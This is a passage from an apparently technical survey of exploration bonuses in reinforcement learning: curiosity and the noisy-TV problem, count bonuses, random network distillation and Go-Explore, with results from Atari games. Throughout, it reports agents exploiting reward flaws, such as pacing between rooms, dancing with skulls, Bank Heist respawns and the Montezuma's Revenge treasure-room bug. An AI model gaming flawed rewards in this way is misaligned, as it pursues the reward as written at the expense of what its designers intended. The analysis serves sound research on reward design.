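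The module also made an agent play Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. The agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying returned it to scenery it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent never saw what lay beyond the pit, so curiosity gave it no incentive to cross. It would also have missed any reward flaw on the far side.

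In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. Agents whose curiosity used features from an inverse model scored higher than a random agent in about three quarters of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues attribute this to game designers placing rewards where a curious player would go anyway. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones.

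### A television with a remote control

The white noise in the Doom test was always there, whatever the agent did. Burda and colleagues built a harder test, in a 3D maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The experimenters then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

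The television drastically slowed learning, both for features from an inverse model and for features from a network with fixed random weights. The evidence is a set of learning curves, with no single summary number. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently when the run was long enough.

The module filters out noise the agent can't cause, such as the leaves, because that noise carries no information about the agent's action. The remote control lets the agent cause noise on the TV. A changed picture is then good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the inverse model's features have to register it, and the forward model can't predict which picture will come.

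Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in standard games. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, they gave the agent in Mario and Space Invaders a channel button, an action that replaced the next image with random photographs. Inverse-model features and random network distillation, which gives a bonus for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network, had been among the best methods in these games but did badly once the button was added. Random network distillation avoids the coin-flip problem in principle, but photographs the agent has never seen are still novel, and a large supply of them takes a long time to become familiar.

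### When the bonus is the flawed reward

The noisy-TV problem can arise from randomness already present in a game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* compared its method with an otherwise identical agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next state. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The cause was sticky actions, which make the emulator repeat the previous action at random. As a result, the model cannot predict whether a character at the edge of a room will stay there or enter the next one.

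The bonus is so large at the edge of a room because the two possible outcomes look completely different. If the extra step happens one time in four and the features of the two outcomes are a distance d apart, the best prediction lies between them and has an average squared error of ¼ × ¾ × d², or about 0.19d². In the middle of a room, a repeated action only shifts the character by a few pixels, so d is small and the noise adds almost nothing to the bonus.

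The agent's final score was 400, below both the 2,497 for PPO without any bonus and the 8,152 with random network distillation. It behaved similarly in Private Eye, where it scored 33 and PPO alone scored 105. In Venture, however, the same bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712.

The agent that paces between two rooms has found a reward flaw, and training has made the exploit a habit. The flaw is in the curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for staying in the same area, and not in the game's score, since pacing earns no points. The argument that unvisited flaws do little harm doesn't apply here, because the bonus itself draws the agent to the flaw. The agent exploited the randomness of sticky actions, which were meant to stop agents from relying on memorised button presses.

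In at least one game, chasing noise also led an agent to a flaw in the score. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through mazes, avoiding the police and trying to reach banks. Each time the car leaves a maze through the side of the screen and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed from gameplay videos that an agent with inverse-model features, trained on curiosity alone, kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because the explosions and the banks' new positions were unpredictable. Now and then a bank reappeared on top of the car, which raised the score. As the agent's score went up, the share of the maze it covered fell sharply.

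That agent was not trained on the score, so the bonus alone led it to the flaw, and the flaw did not reinforce its behavior. If the agent had also received the score, both the score and the bonus would have reinforced the behavior. An experimenter who judged exploration by the score, as researchers often do, would have concluded that the agent was exploring well.

Curiosity has also exposed a fault in an emulator. When Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in two-player Pong, the rallies grew longer until the emulator broke, began cycling through background colours at random and stopped responding to the agents. A prediction-error bonus rewards random colours, but in this case the change crashed the policy.

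Bonuses that don't depend on prediction can also have flaws. *PokeRL* (2026) describes agents for the game Pokémon Red that earn 1.0 for each new tile they step on, 2.0 for reaching a large unexplored region and 50 for catching a Pokémon or winning a battle. The environment reads the character's position from the game's memory, so moving scenery doesn't count as a new place. A bonus for new screens would reward an agent for standing still while animated water or a passing character changes the picture. Unlike static, a repeating animation would run out of new pictures, but it could still keep an agent near its starting point early in training.

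Even with tiles, *PokeRL* needed corrections to its reward. The agent also earns 0.2 for each unit of distance it moves, which could reward pacing back and forth. The designers subtract between 0.02 and 0.2 for standing still, pressing the same button repeatedly or walking in loops, amounts they settled on after several attempts.

### Paying only for what the agent can learn

Most repairs try to pay only for the part of the error that further learning could remove. Bhaskara and Wang put this in one formula:

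bonus = current error − error that will remain after training

They derive it from how much each visit contributes to the model's total improvement over everything the agent has seen. When the improvements from all training steps are added up, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving for each event the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end. Schmidhuber's reward for raw error treats the final error as zero, which is right only if nothing in the environment is random. His reward for learning progress estimates the final error by the model's error on the same event after one training step.

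They tested several bonuses on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border, and its model predicts the pattern from the position. The table gives the model's average error on the half with fixed patterns after 35,000 steps, over five runs.

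| Bonus | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| None, random actions | 2.35 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress over one step | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent rewarded for raw error ended with a model no better than that, which had learned practically nothing about the learnable half. The agent moved into the random half within the first few thousand steps and stayed there.

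Learning progress did much better than raw error, but still slightly worse than acting at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the estimate of learning progress, which rests on a single noisy observation. The coin example suggests another problem. Suppose one training step moves the prediction 1% of the way toward the last outcome. After heads, the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.505, and the error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.245. The bonus is therefore about 0.005, fifty times smaller than the raw-error bonus. But the agent receives it on every flip, because each training step reduces the error on the flip that just happened, even though the model never gets better at predicting the next one.

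To avoid this, the agent has to measure improvement on events the model hasn't yet trained on. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use a second network that learns how large the model's errors were before its latest update. The bonus is the error this network expects minus the error the updated model makes on a fresh observation, both on a logarithmic scale. The bonus averages zero for a coin whose odds the model already knows. They prove that the bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. They concede that it is hard to say how far the proof holds without that assumption.

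This method makes it practical to reward learning progress, an idea Pathak and colleagues had set aside in 2017 because they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues tested it in a car-driving task in which an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers. Without that action, their agent visited 76.5% of the possible regions, behind four other methods, including several older bonuses. With it, coverage fell only to 67.0%, while an agent with inverse-model features fell from 90.9% to 12.8%. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models, which takes more computation, fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. The new method's lead over the disagreement bonus in the noisy task is uncertain, because its results varied by about 15 points between runs and there were only five runs. The evidence is clearer that it resists noise than that it explores better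 in general.

The other approach is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' model predicts both the next image and how uncertain each pixel is, and the bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance. For the coin, the average error is 0.25 and the predicted variance approaches 0.25, so the average bonus approaches zero. On small grids with four or six rooms, the channel button greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for raw error, but hardly affected the corrected agent. With the button present in Mario and Space Invaders, the corrected agent also outperformed every agent it was compared with. In Bank Heist, it covered more of the maze but scored poorly, since the reappearing banks no longer attracted it.

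Hou and colleagues found the same method much weaker in their driving task, where its coverage fell from 33.0% to 13.2%. It did badly there even without noise, so this may not show the method at its best. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out a weakness that is hard to avoid. The noise estimate also comes from a network, and it becomes less reliable the farther the agent goes from what it has seen, which is where an explorer needs it most.

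Bhaskara and Wang's own fix trains a separate network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain for each event. On the random cells, its estimates came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps, long before the main model had finished learning. If the critic underestimates the noise, the agent keeps coming back and collects the data needed to correct the estimate. An overestimate is harder to correct because it makes the bonus small, so the agent seldom returns and collects little new data. The method also counts an event as noise if the main model cannot learn it, even if a larger one could. So far the evidence comes from one grid, and Bhaskara and Wang say they have not tested the method with images or in games.

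The number of states an agent visits can also overstate how well it explores a noisy environment. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared PPO plus random network distillation with an agent that learns to reach a given goal without a novelty bonus. A noisy TV in one room brought the number of distinct states to 371. The agent with the bonus visited 91% of them and the goal-directed agent 36%, but many of those states differed only in what was on the TV. The agent with the bonus also spent two to four times as long in the TV room as the goal-directed agent. The TV lowered its success rate at the task by about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent, so in this case the distraction did little harm.

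None of this is a general solution. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) still calls it an open problem to learn features that make a surprise bonus robust to noise. It describes empowerment as an alternative, which rewards the agent for reaching places where its actions strongly influence what happens next. Empowerment is the information that the next state carries about the action. With four actions it cannot exceed 2 bits, however much static a television shows, but it rewards control, which doesn't necessarily teach the agent anything new. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), which is about language-model agents, counts a system as curious only if its reward comes from getting better at prediction.

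Improving the curiosity bonus can make an agent more likely to reach flaws in the extrinsic reward. In the game of twenty states with a coin, an agent rewarded for raw prediction error may settle at the coin and seldom walk to the end of the row. An agent with a working repair soon leaves the coin, and the row is then the only thing left to learn. Each step along the row, including the last, becomes predictable after a few visits, so the repaired bonus rewards the agent for going all the way to the faulty state.

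## Visit counts and random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge

Instead of predicting what comes next, an agent can count its visits. A count bonus usually takes the form

bonus = β / √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, including the current try, and β is the weight of the bonus. If β is 1, the first try pays 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01.

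The square root comes from statistics. When an agent estimates an action's average reward from n samples, the margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the samples halves it. A bonus of the right size covers the amount by which the agent may have underestimated the action.

### What counting guarantees in a small world

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built an algorithm on this bonus and proved that it learns efficiently. The agent keeps a table with the average reward and the observed next states for every action in every state. It uses the table as a model of the environment and solves

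Q(s, a) = average reward + β/√n(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%.

The theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. For a tolerance ε and a small failure probability δ, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. On all but a limited number of steps, the agent's behaviour from that point on is worth within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of exceptions for S states and A actions is at most

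S² · A / (ε³ · (1 − γ)⁶)

In the proof, an action in a state counts as "known" once the agent has tried it some fixed number of times. Because of the bonus, the agent's estimates are almost certainly never below the true values. If its plan stays among known actions, the estimates are also accurate. The plan's estimated value is then at least the value of the best plan and close to its own true value, so the plan must be nearly the best. If the plan has a fair chance of reaching an unknown action, the agent may do badly, but this can't happen often, because each time the agent tries an unknown action, that action comes closer to being known.

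Strehl and Littman don't discuss mistaken rewards, but the theorem applies equally to rewards the designers intended and rewards they overlooked. In a small world, a counting agent therefore becomes near-optimal for the reward as written, flaws included. The twenty-state game fits the theorem if its rewards are divided by 100 and a new episode begins as soon as the last one ends. With γ = 0.99, pressing "left" forever is then worth 1, and walking to the faulty state every time is worth about 4.5. An agent within 0.5 of the best possible value must therefore collect the faulty reward repeatedly.

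The theorem is little help in predicting how soon this happens. For the twenty states, two actions and ε = 0.5, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps, although an agent acting at random would reach the faulty state in about a million episodes. The bound has to hold for the worst environment of that size, and most are much easier. The theorem also doesn't specify when the exceptions occur. Strehl and Littman point out that an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes when it gets there.

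### Counting screens that never repeat

A table of counts is nearly useless in an Atari game because the skulls and the player move, so almost every screen is new and has a count of zero. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) replaced the table with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each screen based on the screens it has been trained on. They derived a count from how much the model changes after training on a screen once more.

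Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were a table of counts, with N̂ visits to this screen among n̂ in total, then ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a screen seen 10 times in 1,000, ρ is 0.01, ρ′ is 11/1,001, and the formula returns the true count of 10. The formula is useful for a screen that has never occurred but resembles many that have. If the model gives that screen a probability of 0.002 before training on it and 0.004 after, its pseudo-count is about 1. A strange screen whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a pseudo-count of about 0.001.

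The bonus in their experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01). It pays about 0.48 for the strange screen and 0.05 for the familiar-looking one.

They checked the pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in proportion to the real count, although the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the real count, which reached 1,285 by the end.

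Pseudo-counts can also fail to grow. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory needs a density model that learns more and more slowly. If the model instead always moves its probabilities 1% of the way toward the latest screen, the formula gives N̂ = 99ρ. A screen that makes up 5% of the agent's experience then has a pseudo-count of about 5 after both a thousand and a million visits, so its bonus never fades.

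Bellemare and colleagues compared agents with and without the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, using a variant of DQN. Most previously published agents had scored close to zero on average and had seen few of the 24 rooms on the first level. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to get through 15 rooms consistently. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also reduced the number of Atari games in which A3C failed to do clearly better than random play, from 15 of 60 to 10.

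Bellemare and colleagues also connected counts to curiosity by proving that the information their type of model gains from one observation is at most about 1/N̂. In 2009, Kolter and Ng had shown that a bonus no larger than β/n can't give a guarantee like Strehl and Littman's, because the agent stops trying uncertain actions too early. With β = 1, a β/n bonus falls to 0.01 after 100 tries, while the square-root version is still 0.1. An agent rewarded only for what it learns at each moment may therefore leave parts of a small world unexplored and miss any flaws there.

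### Predicting a random network

Random network distillation, or RND, needs neither counts nor a density model. Burda and colleagues use two neural networks that each turn a screen into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to produce the same list as the target, training only on screens the agent has visited. The bonus for reaching the screen sₜ₊₁ is the remaining error:

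bonus = ‖ f̂(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁) ‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's numbers mean nothing in themselves. They are useful because the target always gives the same answer for the same screen, so there is no randomness in the answer that could keep the error high, as there is in the noisy-TV problem.

The bonus would vanish everywhere if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, including those the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so it behaved like a measure of unfamiliarity.

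In their standard set-up, one round of training has five steps:

1. The agent plays 128 steps in each of 128 copies of the game.
2. For every screen it reaches, the program computes the bonus from the two networks.
3. The program rescales the bonuses to keep their size comparable throughout training.
4. PPO updates the policy, using both the game's reward and the bonus.
5. The predictor trains on a quarter of the new screens.

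The run repeats this 30,000 times, which comes to 1.97 billion frames, or a little over a year of continuous play.

The screens also need normalising before they reach the target and the predictor. For each pixel, the program subtracts the average value, divides by the standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs as most networks can. Without normalisation, its outputs may hardly differ from one screen to the next.

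Burda and colleagues discount the game's reward by a factor of 0.999 per step and the bonus by 0.99. The reward for a key 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value at the first rate but would keep less than 1% at the second. Raising the factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the scores, while raising it for the bonus made them worse. Burda and colleagues also end the return from the game's reward when the game is over but let the return from the bonus continue into the next game. They argue that a curious player who dies while trying to reach a secret room loses only the time it takes to get back.

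PPO estimates future return so that it can strengthen actions that turn out better than expected. Since returns add up, the network can estimate the return from each reward with a separate output, called a value head, and the program adds the two estimates. Burda and colleagues expected two heads to help even when both returns stopped at game over, but they found no benefit in that case. Their basic formula adds the two rewards equally, but in training the game's reward counts double.

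### The scores, and how much the bonus explains

The table gives the average final scores for PPO with and without the RND bonus, next to an average human player.

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with RND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
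| Pitfall | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Neither agent found a positive reward in Pitfall. The rewards are so far apart that the bonus either faded before the agent reached one or never led toward one. The two agents performed similarly in Gravitar and Solaris.

Longer training helped in Montezuma's Revenge. A version of the agent with a memory, running in 32 copies of the game, reached an average return of 7,570 after 1.6 billion frames. One of its runs visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once, with a best return of 17,500. With 1,024 copies, the average rose to 10,070. Returns vary widely between runs, which Burda and colleagues attribute partly to single choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

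The bonus's contribution is less clear than the table suggests. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow, and stopped every run at 200 million frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, the 2016 pseudo-counts reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer bonuses, including RND. In most other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and in Gravitar ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin.

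On easier games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy in all but Seaquest, while RND and inverse-model curiosity only matched ε-greedy. The comparison isn't fully fair to RND, since Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus without the other techniques Burda and colleagues had found important, and trained for about a tenth as long as they did. Still, the results suggest that much of the progress on these games came from stronger learning algorithms. They also mean that a bonus doesn't reliably take an agent farther than random actions would, whether toward a reward or toward a flaw in the reward.

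### Skulls and deliberate restarts

Once an RND agent had learned to collect all the points it could get reliably, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this unplanned behavior "dancing with skulls" and saw something similar in Pitfall.

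They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor still predicts them poorly. This fits their record of the bonus during one episode, where many of the peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. An agent that often dies next to a skull collects few screens of itself there, so the bonus lasts longer there than elsewhere.

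The dancing exploits a flaw in the bonus, as did the pacing between two rooms by the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state. The pacing did much more harm because it took the place of playing, whereas the dancing agent had usually collected the points it knew how to get before it began to dance.

Burda and colleagues also designed around a possible exploit. Their return from the novelty bonus continues past game over, but their return from the game's own reward stops there. If it also continued, an agent could find a reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this forever. For example, if a game gives 1 point ten steps from the start and then 1 point every hundred steps, an agent that takes the first point and dies at once earns about ten times as much per step as one that plays on. They don't report an agent that did this.

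The novelty bonus is largely safe from the same exploit, even though its return continues across episodes. The agent sees the screens near the start most often, so the bonus it can collect there by restarting shrinks each time.

### A fading bonus can find a flaw but cannot hold the agent there

In some runs, Burda and colleagues switched off the game's reward and trained agents on the RND bonus alone. One of these agents found 21 rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a best return of 6,700 points, more than the average human. Picking up keys and opening doors leads to new rooms, so agents trained only to seek novelty still found much of the extrinsic reward.

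Once picking up an object had become repetitive, the agent had no incentive to do it again, and its scores were not consistently high.

The game of twenty states gives a numerical example of the same effect. If each press of "right" pays a bonus of 1/√n on the n-th walk to the end, and the discount factor is 0.99, the twenty presses on one walk earn a total discounted bonus of 18.2/√n. Pressing "left" at once instead earns the intended reward of 1, plus a bonus that soon becomes small and is ignored here.

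If there is nothing at the end of the row, walking right is worth more than 1 for about the first 330 walks. After that, the agent does better by going back to "left". If the faulty state gives a reward of 100, the walk is worth at least 82 however small the bonus becomes, so the agent never has a reason to stop. If the program keeps only the sign of each reward, the faulty 100 becomes 1, which is worth 0.83 from 20 steps away. The bonus makes up the difference for about 11,000 walks, and then the agent returns to the intended task.

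The novelty bonus determines whether an agent reaches a flaw in the reward, but the agent keeps exploiting the flaw only if the extrinsic reward favors doing so. Burda and colleagues clipped every game reward to between −1 and 1 when they trained RND agents on Montezuma's Revenge. Clipping limits the effect of a single large mistaken reward, but not of a flaw that gives reward often or is easier to reach than the intended reward.

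A bonus can also fade too early. If an agent repeatedly visits the first half of a route without getting farther, it uses up the bonus there and has less reason to return. Burda and colleagues describe the bonuses as stepping stones to nearby new states, and the policy has to exploit these bonuses before they disappear. When they ran 1,024 copies of the game, they trained the predictor on only one screen in 32 so that the bonus would fade more slowly. Go-Explore was designed partly to fix this loss of interest in half-explored places.

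### No reported exploit in the games themselves

Burda and colleagues, who watched their agents closely enough to notice the skulls, report no RND agent collecting points through a fault in a game or emulator. Bellemare and colleagues and Ali Taïga and colleagues don't describe any such exploit either. For Montezuma's Revenge, this is reasonable evidence that the agents found no obvious exploit. The evidence is weaker for the dozens of other games, because researchers mostly judge play in those by score, and an exploit that raises the score looks like good play.

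There are also reasons to expect few such discoveries. RND agents rarely got past the first level. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on Go-Explore, describes a fault that appears only above a million points, where the score counter overflows and the emulator reports a reward of −1 million. No earlier agent had come anywhere near that score in Montezuma's Revenge. (This fault punishes the agent, so it isn't a reward flaw, but it shows how much of the game earlier agents had left unexplored.)

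Burda and colleagues say that their bonus handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions whose benefits come much later, such as saving two keys for the last doors in Montezuma's Revenge. An exploit that needs long preparation would be equally hard to find.

The bonuses also miss some kinds of novelty. The density model of Bellemare and colleagues ignores the order of events, and RND's two networks process one frame at a time. If an exploit depends on taking ordinary actions in an unusual order, or on a value in the game's memory that the screen doesn't show, the screens look familiar until it succeeds. The agent gets no extra bonus for approaching the exploit and would have to find it by accident.

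### Later methods

Some later work keeps the bonus out of the policy that the designers intend to use. *LESSON* (Kim, Kim and Sung, 2023) trains two policies at once. The first explores by switching between acting greedily for the game's reward, acting at random, repeating a random action, and seeking the RND bonus, and it learns which of these is worth using at each stage. The second is a DQN-style policy that learns from the data the first collects, but only from the game's reward. In a test on an empty grid, the exploring policy mostly sought the bonus at first and switched to acting greedily once it had learned to reach the goal.

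Training a second policy protects the final policy from flaws in the bonus, such as the explorer's attraction to skulls, but not from flaws in the extrinsic reward, because the second policy learns from whatever the explorer has found.

Another line of work changes the bonus so that it can't alter which policy is best. It builds on a result from 1999 about potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and pays

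bonus = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ignoring the discount, a move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5 gives a bonus of 3, and the move back gives −3. An agent that gets a bonus for jumping over a skull therefore loses it when it returns. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and ends.

Exploration bonuses don't fit this form directly, because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the result to potentials that depend on any variables, provided that the task is episodic and the potential meets a condition at the end of each episode. The later paper *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert most leading bonuses into this form. Both report that the conversion stopped agents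 from hacking the bonus and, in some cases, sped up training.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains how to treat curiosity in the same way. The potential of a state is the prediction error of a model that is frozen during each episode, much like RND's error with the predictor's training paused. Designers can update the model between batches of episodes, but updating it during an episode would break the guarantee. The agent still gains by moving toward unfamiliar states, but it can't collect the gain twice by moving back and forth.

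These guarantees apply to the bonus, not to the extrinsic reward. If the best policy for the extrinsic reward exploits a flaw, a method that preserves the best policy also preserves the exploit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which tests a method of this kind with RND in Montezuma's Revenge, also divides the game's rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping them to between −1 and 1. Clipping removes the difference between a reward of 1,000 and one of 2,000, so it can change which policy is best. In the game of twenty states, dividing by 1,000 would reduce the intended reward to 0.001 and the faulty one to 0.1, which is still a hundred times as large.

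## Go-Explore and the treasure room bug

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search method that stores the unfamiliar places it reaches and later starts again from them, without using an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method's policies scored almost four times as many points as the best earlier method that learned without human demonstrations. In most of the runs that finished the first level, the highest-scoring play used a bug in the game that gives unlimited points.

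### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that exploration bonuses fail in hard games for two reasons, which they call detachment and derailment.

Detachment means that the agent loses track of a place it was still exploring. In the paper's example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, using up the bonus along the way. Then it wanders into the east maze, where the bonus is still fresh, and explores that whole maze. By then its network has probably forgotten the way through the west maze. The unexplored half would still give a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, so nothing leads the agent back. The bonus could be made to grow back over time, but then the same thing could happen again.

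Derailment happens when an agent does try to go back, but the random actions that help it find new behaviour also take it off the route, as happened to the ε-greedy agent on the chain of 40 states. If the route takes 500 exact actions, any slip is fatal, and the agent picks 1% of its actions at random, it arrives in about 0.7% of its attempts. With less randomness it would arrive more often but would try few new things.

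Go-Explore avoids detachment by keeping a permanent list of places, and derailment by returning to a place without any randomness before it explores. Both problems can accidentally keep an agent from reaching a reward flaw. For example, an agent with a novelty bonus may come close to a flaw, forget the way and never return. Go-Explore stores the route, so it can go back and explore further.

### The archive and the search

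A typical Atari game has far too many screens to store separately, so the program groups similar ones into cells. It turns each screen grey, shrinks it to 11 × 8 pixels and rounds the brightness of each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 8. If a skull moves a few pixels, the new screen will often fall into the same cell as the old one, but screens of two different rooms usually won't share a cell. Ecoffet and colleagues found these settings by trying many combinations.

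The archive holds one entry per cell, with the sequence of actions that led there from the start of the game, a saved copy of the emulator's state, the score so far and the length of the sequence. At first it contains only the opening state. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a cell from the archive at random, favouring cells it has rarely chosen or seen.
2. It restores the emulator to the saved state for that cell.
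3. It plays 100 random actions, with a 95% chance each time of repeating the previous action.
4. It adds every new cell it reached to the archive. If it reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the old entry.

This phase uses no neural network, and the program learns nothing about how to play. Each burst of 100 actions covers less than seven seconds of game time.

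In the version with shrunken images, the weight of a cell in the first step is, apart from a negligible constant,

weight = 1 + 0.1 / √(c + 0.001) + 0.3 / √(v + 0.001)

where c is how often the program has chosen the cell and v how often it has seen it. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. One that it has chosen 100 times and seen 10,000 times has a weight of about 1.01. The formula has the same inverse square root as a count bonus, but it only decides where the search starts next, and nobody trains an agent on it. A flaw like the noisy TV could therefore waste the search's time, but couldn't become a habit of the final policy.

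In the game of twenty states, the archive greatly reduces the number of tries needed to reach the faulty state. A simplified version of Go-Explore could choose among its stored states with equal probability and take one random action from the chosen state. With k states in the archive, it picks the farthest one once in k tries on average and then presses "right" half the time, so it needs an average of 2k tries to get one state farther. Over all twenty states, this adds up to an average of 420 tries, while random play from the start needs about a million episodes.

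Restoring saved states let the search finish the first level 45 times faster than replaying each sequence from the start would have, according to Ecoffet and colleagues' first announcement of the method, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (2018). The announcement started a debate about whether it was fair to compare Go-Explore with agents that never restore a state and face random events throughout training. The team replied that many practical problems have a simulator, and that it doesn't matter how a policy was found if it is reliable in the end. But they accepted that some problems, such as learning directly in the real world, need a method that copes with randomness during training.

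### From a sequence to a policy

The search produces sequences of button presses that work only if the game runs exactly as before. If an enemy starts a few frames later, the sequence fails. The second phase, robustification, trains a neural network to get the same score when the game includes randomness.

Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward algorithm of Tim Salimans and Richard Chen. An agent trained with it had already found an exploit in the same game. The algorithm starts the agent near the end of a recorded sequence and trains it with PPO until it collects at least as much reward from there as the recording did. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. During this training, sticky actions and a random delay at the start make the game unpredictable.

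The agent is trained only on the game's reward, so it can depart from the recording by taking shortcuts and dropping useless detours. Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with agents trained on novelty bonuses, which often jump for no reason or visit dead ends because they were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states. They suggest that those agents would benefit from a final phase of training on the game's reward alone. That would remove habits such as dancing with skulls, but it would also train the agent to exploit any flaw in the game's reward that exploration had uncovered.

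Robustification worked in 40% of attempts with one recording and in every attempt with ten recordings at once. It also took more frames than the search phase, about 4.4 billion for each policy compared with 1.2 billion for each search.

### The treasure room

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room. According to AtariProtos, a website about Atari games, the player is supposed to have a few seconds to grab as many jewels as possible, then fall through the floor into the next level.

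Players had found a way to stay in the treasure room. According to Atari Compendium's *Montezuma's Revenge* page, a player who keeps pushing against the right side of the room, where they came in, until the music stops will not fall through the floor. They can then collect unlimited treasure, even enough to make the score counter roll over at a million, but they can never leave. Atarimania's entry for the game describes the same trick. The treasure room curse, as players call it, is a fault in the game itself, which came out in 1984.

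Each gem is worth 1,000 points, and new ones keep appearing. Since the game's score is the reward, a trapped player continues to collect a high reward without making further progress. Many researchers had used the game for years, but few earlier agents got far enough to find this flaw in its reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the search 100 times, for 1.2 billion frames each. Each run visited 35 rooms on average, and 57 runs finished the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring sequence in the archive used the bug.

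Random actions probably produced such a specific trick because the program had a 95% chance of repeating its previous action at each step. Neither description gives the length of the push, but suppose it has to last three seconds, which is 45 actions. If the program drew a new action each time from the 18 available, the chance of drawing "right" 45 times in a row would be less than one in 10⁵⁶. With repetition it is about one in 150, and the saved states let the search try again from the doorway any number of times.

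### Why the search kept using the bug

Novelty alone wouldn't have kept the search in the treasure room for long, because after a few gems most screens there look like earlier ones and add few new cells, much as an RND bonus fades as screens become familiar.

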